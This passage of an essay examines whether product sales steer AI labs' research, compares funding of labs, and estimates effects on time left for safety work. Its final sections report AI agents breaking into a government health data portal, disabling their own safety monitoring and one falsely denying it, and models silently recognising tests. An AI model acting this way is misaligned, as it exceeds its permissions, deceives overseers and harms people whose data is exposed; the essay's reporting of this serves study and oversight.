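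Tworek's departure is the best-documented case involving a neglected approach. He left OpenAI in January 2026, after seven years, to pursue research he said was hard to do there. He wanted to work on continual learning, and people close to him said the company's leaders had refused his requests for more computing power and staff. Others familiar with the dispute said Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought language models were more promising. Both accounts could be accurate, because a lab short of chips has to judge which ideas are worth testing, and it will turn down more of them when its products need the same chips.

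OpenAI continued to reorganise during 2026. In April it moved the work of its OpenAI for Science team into the groups responsible for models, products and infrastructure, and the team's research tool, Prism, was to join the Codex coding team (Quartz, 2026). In November it disbanded its separate robotics team, saying that general models such as GPT-6 Astra had proved able to control robots directly (Shao, 2026). At the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on video models like Sora, which have to represent something of how the physical world behaves.

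OpenAI also closed a robotics team in 2020, partly because it had too little robot data and saw a quicker path to AGI. It had hardly any products to sell then, so scientific judgement alone can lead a lab to drop robotics. In 2026, though, it was making heavy losses and under pressure to cut costs, and it had already closed Sora, largely for commercial reasons. Closing Sora may have weakened the video-based approach before anyone could compare it fairly with the general models.

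SpaceX's AI group, too, laid off around 60 people who worked on its Grok Imagine video and image tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

Meta also shifted towards language models. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg turned to releasing language models and AI products quickly after the company's Llama 4 model disappointed. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR, its long-term research laboratory, and others in product and infrastructure teams. The company's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the cuts were meant to speed up decisions, according to Fortune.

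Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left soon afterwards to work on world models. According to The Decoder, he said product teams had passed over new ideas in favour of what was "essentially safe and proven". Advertising pays for most of Meta's computing, so AI sales can't have forced the change directly, but competition with companies that sell AI probably contributed.

The machine-learning researcher John Langford faults Microsoft for preferring scale to research. In September 2026 the company moved AI Frontiers, a research group of about 50 people that he had helped found, into its larger Microsoft AI division. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) describes the division's philosophy as making models bigger and "aggressively not research". From a business perspective, he writes, "returns to scale are far more predictable than returns to research". Microsoft promised on its website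 that the group's research on agents and models would continue, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026).

One of the designs that Langford had worked on would have made language models cheaper. In tests, a version with one billion parameters did about as well as standard models trained on roughly 50 percent more text. A company that sells models should want that saving, so if Microsoft really passed the design over, pressure to sell products is a poor explanation. Managers' dislike of uncertain projects is a better one, though investors who want predictable results may encourage that dislike.

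Departures alone are weak evidence of why research changed. The theoretical physicist Yin Xi left OpenAI in November, about five months after his hiring was reported, and spoke only of exploring new directions, according to 凤凰网's *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026). Accounts from people who leave over strategy also tend to favour the work that lost support, because those people believed in it, and the colleagues who prevailed rarely give interviews about the dispute.

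### Do labs agree because language models work?

Labs may have converged on language models simply because these models keep improving. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University, for example, thinks OpenAI no longer sees robotics as "a special problem" but as one more use of general intelligence, like law or finance. If a general model can control a robot better than a model built for the purpose, closing the specialised robotics team makes scientific as well as commercial sense.

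Labs still do research that brings in no sales. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Anthropic announced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in the week it completed its share sale (凤凰网).

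These results are good evidence that labs work on more than what customers buy, but weak evidence that they fund other approaches, because mathematics suits the same training methods as code. The work can also be cheap. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. Famous proofs are good publicity for a company that sells models or shares.

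Language models have had most of the money, chips and engineers for years, so another approach can look worse merely because it is less developed. Langford noticed after ChatGPT's release that one person with a clever idea could no longer make comparisons strong enough to convince others. As frontier models improve, researchers need more compute to show that a new idea works, and those working on alternatives to language models have the most trouble getting it.

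As revenue grows, a lab can spend more on unusual ideas even while giving them a smaller share of its research budget. If a lab spent a fifth of a $1 billion budget on them and later a twentieth of an $8 billion budget, the amount would double from $200 million to $400 million. Money for other approaches has also grown outside the big labs. LeCun's new company sought a valuation of about $3.5 billion before its launch, according to Smith (2025), though that is less than a four-hundredth of what Anthropic was worth a year later.

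Even if selling products leads labs to neglect some research, general systems may not arrive much later. Tworek regards continual learning as one of the last pieces missing from a general system, yet still expects such a system by 2029. Labs also hope that AI will soon do research itself, and Chen describes OpenAI's long-term plan as leading to an automated researcher. If today's methods are enough to build one, automated researchers can return to the neglected ideas, and commercial pressure will have changed only the order of the work. But if an automated researcher needs continual learning, the years of neglect would delay it and everything that depends on it.

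### What would tell the explanations apart?

Labs have had both commercial and scientific reasons for most of their decisions, so the cases above don't separate the effect of sales from that of scientific judgement. Some comparisons could do so.

| Comparison | Expected if sales steer research | Expected if results steer research |
|---|---|---|
| Language models and another approach with equal compute and engineering | The other approach does as well, yet labs ignore it | The other approach does worse |
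| Research before and after demand changes for an outside reason, such as a new law | Research follows the demand | Research stays where it was |
| Labs with and without AI sales | Labs with sales narrow much more | Both narrow about equally |
| Dates of cuts and of scientific results | Labs cut first and learn later | Labs cut after a disappointing result |

Changes in demand would provide the strongest evidence, as they did in the study of drugs, but they would have to affect one use of AI without changing the technology itself. A law barring AI from a large line of work might do this. Comparing labs is easier but less reliable, because a lab without AI sales, such as Meta, still competes with labs that have them.

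Testing different approaches with equal compute is expensive at the frontier, and a lab that has already chosen language models has little reason to pay for it. Public money could fund smaller tests, but they would miss the benefits of an approach that helps only at large scale.

Figures showing how much compute each research direction receives would help most in judging whether some directions are neglected. Anthropic has proposed making compute figures public. If those figures separated the next product model from other research, and gave amounts as well as shares, outsiders could check statements like Chen's and see whether spending on unusual ideas falls when sales are lower than expected.

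## What happened at labs that do not live on product sales?

Google, Meta and DeepSeek all trained advanced language models with money they had earned elsewhere, while investors initially funded SpaceX's AI division. Several start-ups founded since 2024 are doing research before seeking customers. These companies are the closest comparison group for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the comparison is rough because they all watch the leaders closely.

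### Google DeepMind and Meta

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. For years its only customers were other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and that year Google waived £1.1 billion that the lab owed it.

With that backing, DeepMind worked on problems that no customer was paying it to solve. In 2016, its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its AlphaFold program predicts the shapes of proteins, work that won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2017, researchers elsewhere in Google published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 but did not make it a public product until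 after ChatGPT launched.

The release of ChatGPT ended that freedom, even though Google was not short of money. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group. The combined lab's biggest project became Gemini, a family of language models that Google sells through subscriptions and its cloud business.

Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, a third more than Anthropic. The true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves Gemini to companies and rents chips to other developers.

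On 27 October 2026, Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, came sixth with 50 points in a ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines nine tests of AI models into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The ranking predates the models that both companies released in November.

Meta has paid for AI research with advertising revenue since 2013, when it hired Yann LeCun to start the lab now called FAIR. From 2023 it let people download its Llama language models. After Llama 4 disappointed, Mark Zuckerberg gathered the work into a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which used computing power equal to about 1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but did not make it available to download. No Meta model was in the top six in October, so plenty of money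 and chips have not been enough to return the company to the frontier.

Advertising may not keep covering all of either lab's costs. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together had $191 billion in free cash flow (cash left after investment) in 2025 but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026. Their net borrowing rose from $90 billion in all of 2025 to $163 billion in those six months. In June Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A parent company that borrows to build data centres has to convince lenders that customers will want AI, even if its own lab sells very little.

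### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in China in 2023 and funded it with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 publicly. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone could run it. In 2024 Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was American restrictions on advanced chips and had never been money.

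Two years later, in June 2026, DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in its first outside funding round (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, which kept him in control. A second round followed in the autumn. DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount, but company records reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) show that the new investors received 17.3 percent of a company worth about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). That implies an investment of about 106 billion yuan ($16 billion), close to the 105.5 billion yuan target reported earlier.

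The two rounds together raised about $23 billion. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, but estimates of its annualized revenue range from $0.5 billion to $1 billion, so investors supplied at least 23 times its annual revenue in about six months. DeepSeek has not given its reasons for raising the money, but it probably needs it because chips have become easier for Chinese firms to get while frontier research has become too expensive for one hedge fund.

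DeepSeek is also preparing to go public in Shanghai. It had hired a securities firm to arrange the listing and was about to appoint its first finance chief in September, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

Its V4.1 Flash was among the strongest models with published weights in October, but that group had fallen further behind the leading model. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, 12 points below the leader, though Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The gap had previously been 3 points. Part of the change may come from the test itself, because Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt the index so that 60 percent of it rests on questions or answers that developers can't see. A model prepared for public tests would lose ground on such an index without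 getting any worse.

### SpaceX's AI division

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with money from investors, merged it with his social network X in 2025 and sold it to SpaceX in February 2026. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 615,000 H100 equivalents of compute, the least of the five big American labs and roughly a third of OpenAI's total.

SpaceX almost caught up in August 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gives its new model 61 points on the older index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.6's price per token was at least 60 percent lower than either rival's. SpaceX therefore got a model close to the best with far less compute than its rivals, but by late October no Grok model was in the top six.

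Meanwhile the division found a different source of income in renting data centres to other labs, including Anthropic and Google. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the AI segment's revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion. At the reported $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's lease would have supplied about half of the $7.56 billion, so Anthropic's customers now indirectly help to pay for a competitor's research.

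SpaceX also sells AI products. It attributes the growth to cloud contracts, wider use of Grok and its purchase of the code editor company Cursor, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Advertising brought in only $538 million. The AI division spent $16.4 billion on capital projects that quarter, more than twice its revenue, so the rest had to come from SpaceX's other businesses, shareholders or lenders.

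### Start-ups that put research first

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with the sole aim of building a safe system far more capable than people. The founders said their business model would keep the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". By late 2025 the company had released nothing and had raised $3 billion, most recently at a $32 billion valuation.

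That $3 billion would pay Anthropic's compute bill for about four weeks at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the gap in research is smaller than it looks, because larger labs spend so much of their compute on customers. He has a point, but even if only half of Anthropic's compute went to research, $3 billion would cover about eight weeks of that half. Sutskever also told Patel that his company might release something before reaching its final goal, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

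Other founders started selling sooner:

- Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 and released its first product, a service for customising models, about three months later.
- World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, works on models that understand three-dimensional space. In November 2025 it launched Marble, which turns text and pictures into 3D scenes and has paid plans.
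- LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. It had no product at that point.

None of these companies has shown a general model that competes with the leading labs' models. Most weren't trying to, so this is weak evidence of whether their approaches work.

### The Chinese labs that do sell

Chinese labs have had paying customers for years but earn little from them. Six leading firms together make about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic make combined. Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* gives annualized revenue figures from Epoch AI's report: about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax.

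Chinese labs' models are in demand. In mid-July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models, were all Chinese, according to Fortune (2026). But most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so anyone with chips can sell the same models.

Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026, publishing the weights and offering the model at half price on OpenRouter the same day. Twelve other companies were selling it a day later, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days, while total use of the model rose 17 percent.

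Chinese labs have responded by asking for a share of other companies' sales. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K3 model requires any company that sells access to models and earns over $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement, and Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30 percent of what the American cloud companies make from K3. Courts may not enforce such terms, because it is unclear whether computer-produced weights can be copyrighted. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reports that some developers are also raising prices.

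MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their accounts are public. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 MiniMax had a gross margin of 17.9 percent and spent 2.5 times its revenue on research and development. Gross profit therefore covered about 7 percent of that spending.

Z.ai's annualized revenue grew about twentyfold between January and August, to $1.6 billion, according to iFeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026). It achieved this growth by moving from building private systems for government bodies, state companies and banks to selling general access to its models. Private systems fell from 73.7 percent of revenue in 2025 to 13.5 percent in the first half of 2026. They had a gross margin of about 49 percent in 2025, and model access earns about half that, but Z.ai found that each installation cost too much to deliver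 and maintain.

MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion in all of 2025. They rely on investors to pay for their research, which makes them more like Safe Superintelligence than Anthropic.

Parent companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba can gain a lot from AI models that earn little directly. Cheap AI video has helped fill ByteDance's platforms with short dramas, whose makers buy advertising there to attract viewers. There were about 128,000 of these dramas in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025.

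### The results side by side

| Lab | Main source of money | What it released | How close it came to the frontier | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's advertising | AlphaGo, AlphaFold, Gemini | Sixth in October 2026, 8 points behind | Google sells Gemini |
| Meta's lab | Meta's advertising | Llama, Muse Spark | Outside the top six in October 2026 | Earns mainly through Meta's advertising |
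| DeepSeek | Hedge fund until June 2026, then investors as well | V3, R1, V4 | Near o1 in January 2025, at least 12 points behind in October 2026 | Sells model access and is preparing to list |
| SpaceX's AI division | Investors, then SpaceX and rent from rivals | Grok | 2 points behind in August 2026, outside the top six in October | Rents out chips, sells Grok and Cursor |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors | Nothing by late 2025 | No public model to test | None by late 2025 |
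| Thinking Machines, World Labs, AMI Labs | Investors | Tools for customising models, 3D scenes | Different aims | Two of the three sell |
| Z.ai, MiniMax | Mostly shareholders | GLM language models, MiniMax's language and video models | At least 12 points behind in October 2026 | Have sold throughout |

### Does frontier work need customers?

A lab can get close to the frontier without relying on product sales if someone else funds it. Google has done so for years, xAI did so for a few weeks in 2026, and DeepSeek came close in 2025. But the cost keeps rising. High-Flyer alone could support DeepSeek when it built R1, but a year and a half later DeepSeek needed outside investors. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so very few owners could fund a rival with their own money.

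The two labs that earn the most from models also held the top five places in October. Revenue may have helped them get there, or their models may have been better to begin with and attracted more customers. Revenue alone looks like an incomplete explanation, because Google probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025 and still fell behind in agentic programming. Anthropic has added a great deal of compute since then, so this comparison is rough.

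The ranking also favors labs with customers. Artificial Analysis built its index to reflect how people use models today, and gives half the weight to coding and office work. A lab that led in robotics would get no credit for it in the index.

### Did freedom from sales lead to different research?

For about a decade, DeepMind could pursue a broad range of research without relying on product sales. A lab that had to fund itself through sales in 2016 would have struggled to justify building a program that played Go. DeepMind still does some of that broader research, including a series of world models called Genie, but it now focuses mostly on Gemini.

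Independence from product sales has made less difference at other labs. xAI did not need to please customers at first, yet it built the same kind of language models as OpenAI. DeepSeek also worked on language models, though it used more than 70 percent of its compute for training, a larger share than OpenAI did in 2025. Its best-known contributions were ways to train and run these models with fewer chips, which it needed because chips were hard to get.

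The start-ups pursuing world models are doing different research, but their founders chose that direction before they had investors. LeCun had argued for world models for years while working at Meta. His case shows that investors will fund an unusual idea when a famous scientist proposes it, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary lab would do if it no longer needed customers.

### Why so many of them start selling

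Nearly every lab in the table now sells something or is preparing to, and cost is only part of the reason. Google could have afforded to keep LaMDA unreleased, but it feared losing search users to a rival. DeepSeek's new investors expect a return. SpaceX had more data centres than its own models needed, and rivals short of chips were ready to pay a high price for them. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest exception, but it was only about a year and a half old when Sutskever began to talk about releasing something early, whereas OpenAI was in its fifth year when it sold its first product.

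### Followers and their investors

About ten organisations are too few to show how much sales matter, especially when they also differ in size, country, leadership and access to chips. They aren't independent of the leaders either, since followers can copy what worked. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in its complaint about distillation, though it counted only about 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek, a small fraction of MiniMax's total. DeepSeek's success with R1 therefore doesn't show that a hedge fund could have paid for the discoveries that came before it.

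Investors in these labs also consider what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. In November, DeepSeek was valued at between 92 and 183 times its annualized revenue, depending on the sales estimate, while Anthropic was valued at about 22 times. DeepSeek's current sales don't explain that price. Its investors are probably betting that it will one day earn as the American leaders do, and they might have paid far less if those leaders had failed to find customers. Comparisons with these labs therefore understate how much AI research depends on product revenue, because some of the money that seems to come from elsewhere would not have been invested without it.

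## Does the commercial route leave more or less time for safety work?

Paying customers, and the investment they attracted, probably brought frontier AI forward by 6 to 18 months in their first three years. That leaves less time for safety work only if the work itself doesn't speed up, and the same money can speed it up. Safety time is the difference between two quantities:

safety time = A − S

Safety time is the number of years until systems of a given capability exist, minus the number of years that the safety work for those systems needs. Suppose a dangerous system is six years away and the work needs eight, so that safety time is −2 years. If revenue brings the system a year closer but pays for enough researchers and chips to finish the work in six and a half years, safety time rises to −1.5 years, and the work still finishes too late, but by six months less.

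Forecasters regularly estimate A. In spring 2026 Todd thought that existing trends would lead to something like AGI in three to four years, or in one to two if progress accelerated. S is much harder to estimate, because researchers disagree about what safety work has to achieve. Developers sometimes set deadlines for narrow tasks, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows. In February 2026 the company decided to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But it started with a method in mind and a clear test of success, which harder safety problems often lack.

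A year of safety work may also be worth more at some times than at others. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, expects most of the effective work to happen when people can study systems close to the dangerous ones, because those systems will show realistic versions of problems such as deception. Let k be the value of a "late" year, when such systems exist, measured in early years. If revenue brings the dangerous system d years closer but lengthens the late period by y years, the early period shrinks by d + y years. The amount of safety work done then changes by:

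ky − (d + y) = (k − 1)y − d

The total rises only if y exceeds d ÷ (k − 1). The table applies this to the 6 to 18 months above, with staff and chips held constant.

| Value of a late year | Extra late time needed if the system arrives 6 months sooner | If it arrives 18 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 early years | 12 months | 36 months |
| 2 early years | 6 months | 18 months |
| 3 early years | 3 months | 9 months |

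Nobody has measured k. People also disagree about whether early commercial spending lengthens the late period at all.

### Did making models usable hasten investment?

Christiano wrote the post to answer critics who thought his own safety research had left less time for safety work. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano saw RLHF as a basic version of the methods that stronger systems would need, and wanted it working so that researchers could study how it fails. RLHF also makes a chatbot easier to sell, because it makes the chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass its owner.

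Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He argued that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits, and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. He put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, assumed that it varied by about half from year to year, and attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that.

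Christiano could accept that $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of such a broad total, but he thought an increase of that size in a single year would bring AGI less than a week closer. The two also estimated the overall effect of releasing ChatGPT.

| Who | What the estimate covers | AGI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
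| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher because he thought that the new money would go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

They also disagreed about how much RLHF improves a model. Christiano had seen only modest gains between two OpenAI models, one trained with full RLHF and the other on highly rated answers. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially useless. He thought Microsoft had probably trained it without RLHF. Christiano blamed poor training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the two OpenAI models may have differed in other ways and Sydney could search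 the web, which gave users another way to provoke it.

The estimate that three years without paying customers would mean a delay of 6 to 18 months allows a rough check. Christiano thought the public would have noticed how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If the delay builds up evenly, three and a half months without customers would have meant a delay of about 2.5 to 8 weeks. That overlaps with the upper part of Christiano's range and only just reaches Habryka's. Habryka would attribute at least half of this delay to RLHF, and Christiano less, since he gave more credit to the free and convenient chat window. RLHF research therefore probably shortened the time left for safety work by weeks rather than months.

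Habryka also worried that ChatGPT would draw more companies into the race. Google's merger of its AI groups and the founding of xAI in 2023 suggest he was largely right.

### Does early spending prevent a later jump?

Christiano also argued that holding back useful AI would slow progress now and speed it up later, because people would keep underestimating the technology and then invest heavily all at once when they discovered their mistake. He would rather see the training run for the first transformative system cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because the higher figure leaves less room for a sudden increase in spending.

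In Davidson's compute-centric model, published by Open Philanthropy, better software, cheaper chips and higher spending all raise effective compute, but only spending can jump suddenly. Suppose nobody sells AI and the largest training run stays at $1 billion for five years. If chips get 30 percent cheaper each year, which is Todd's figure for the long-run trend, $1 billion buys six times as much compute by the end. If investors then see what AI can do and fund a $10 billion run, effective compute jumps tenfold. If products had convinced them from the start, spending could have reached $10 billion by growing 58 percent a year. That path has no sudden jump, but it reaches each level of compute along the way sooner.

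Christiano had made a broader case for gradual change in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Weaker AI would then have transformed the economy, and given people time to learn, before the strongest systems existed. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, disagrees with him and thinks a system could become far more capable with little warning. In that case, years of selling weaker systems would teach people much less and would not make up for the lost time.

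OpenAI adopted the gradual view as its strategy in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which proposes releasing a series of steadily stronger systems so that people can adapt. OpenAI also prefers AGI to come soon, partly because a compute overhang would then be smaller. Hadshar and Lintz, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, add that the frontier labs are still few, all Western and perhaps unusually cautious, and that they are easy to identify because they need huge amounts of computing. The success of AI products has weakened part of this argument by attracting more companies.

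The main objection is that products pay for new chips as well as using up existing ones. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* made this objection in February 2024, after The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for chip production. One percent of that sum would nearly have doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. More chips would bring AGI closer and also increase the overhang that Altman had said he wanted to avoid.

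Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives evidence for both sides. Before ChatGPT, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. According to the essay, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since early 2022, though the seven-month doubling time it also gives implies closer to 170-fold. Much of the early growth used spare capacity that would otherwise have been available for a sudden jump, and that capacity is now running out. One analyst expects AI to take most of the world's computer memory production this year and 69 percent next year.

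Few AI chips now sit idle, but those serving customers could be switched to other work. OpenAI used about half of its compute for customers in 2025, so turning them away would have doubled its research compute, the same gain as six months of growth at a fourfold yearly rate. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute, so a government that gave them all of it would have multiplied their supply five to seven times. Todd estimates that the world's chips could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. If a general system needed no more compute than GPT-5, an enormous number of copies could run as soon as it existed, largely on chips bought to serve customers.

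The overhang argument is therefore a better defence of the spending of 2022 and 2023 than of today's. Early products gradually turned gaming-chip capacity into AI capacity, while revenue now helps build a stock of chips that a general system could use from its first day. Today's spending could still lengthen the late period if physical limits slow compute growth before general systems arrive, but at the pace Todd describes, general systems may well come first.

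### How much of the money goes to safety work?

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its AI research compute in July 2026, according to EconoTimes. If research took $3.1 billion to $6.5 billion of its compute spending in the third quarter, as the range of serving costs discussed earlier implies, 6 percent of that is roughly $190 million to $390 million. The same share of Anthropic's 2025 research compute would have been about $250 million for the whole year, so revenue has probably multiplied the annual rate of spending on safety compute by three to six.

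A constant share would not meet the standard in OpenAI's 2023 plan, which called for safety to progress faster relative to capability over time. Anthropic has published too few figures for outsiders to tell whether its share is rising or falling. It plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company to check such measurements.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team working on the control of systems smarter than people 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It dissolved the team within a year, after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was on the losing side of an argument about resources, but the team's short life shows that a lab's promise of a share of its compute means little without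 regular reporting. At the time, OpenAI's sales covered less than half the cost of its research compute, so product teams and safety researchers were competing for chips that investors had largely paid for.

More chips do not shorten S, the time safety work takes, in proportion. If safety research follows the formula that gives labour and compute equal weight, quadrupling compute with the same staff only doubles output. AI agents may supply some of the missing labour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. People also still decided which research to do, so agents speed up whatever work managers assign them. A lab under pressure to release its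 next model has a reason to assign them to that model before safety research.

### What failures in use teach

OpenAI's 2023 plan is based on the idea that people learn about risks by using weaker systems. Such use has revealed some failures, including the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025.

The evidence from agents is more serious. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, 2026). In June, one of its agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of this until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In two more cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied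 having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a similar report from 9 October, on unintended actions that staff saw during tests and in the company's own use of Claude. A lab that built agents only for its own programmers would have seen many of the same failures, so customers deserve only part of the credit for revealing them. Sales helped by funding agents capable enough to fail in these ways, and by making the companies well known enough that governments and journalists asked questions. Commercial use also exposes agents to a far wider range of tasks and attackers than a lab's own staff would supply.

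Using a model reveals only the failures that leave visible evidence. A model looks safe if it gives wrong answers that nobody can check, or if it behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers need to examine the model's internal workings to find such cases.

### Reading models from the inside

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description. The other learns to rebuild the activity from that description alone, which fails if the description leaves out something important. The training rewards both copies when the rebuilt version is close to the original.

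Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without writing this down, and other methods supported the finding. The method's training does not directly reward true descriptions, so researchers still have to check each one another way. The method also needs two more models as large as the one being studied, so a rich lab can use it on its best model more easily than a university can. It is a fair example of commercial money shortening S, and of a safety tool developed by a company that sells models.

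On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities. It had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating, and they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

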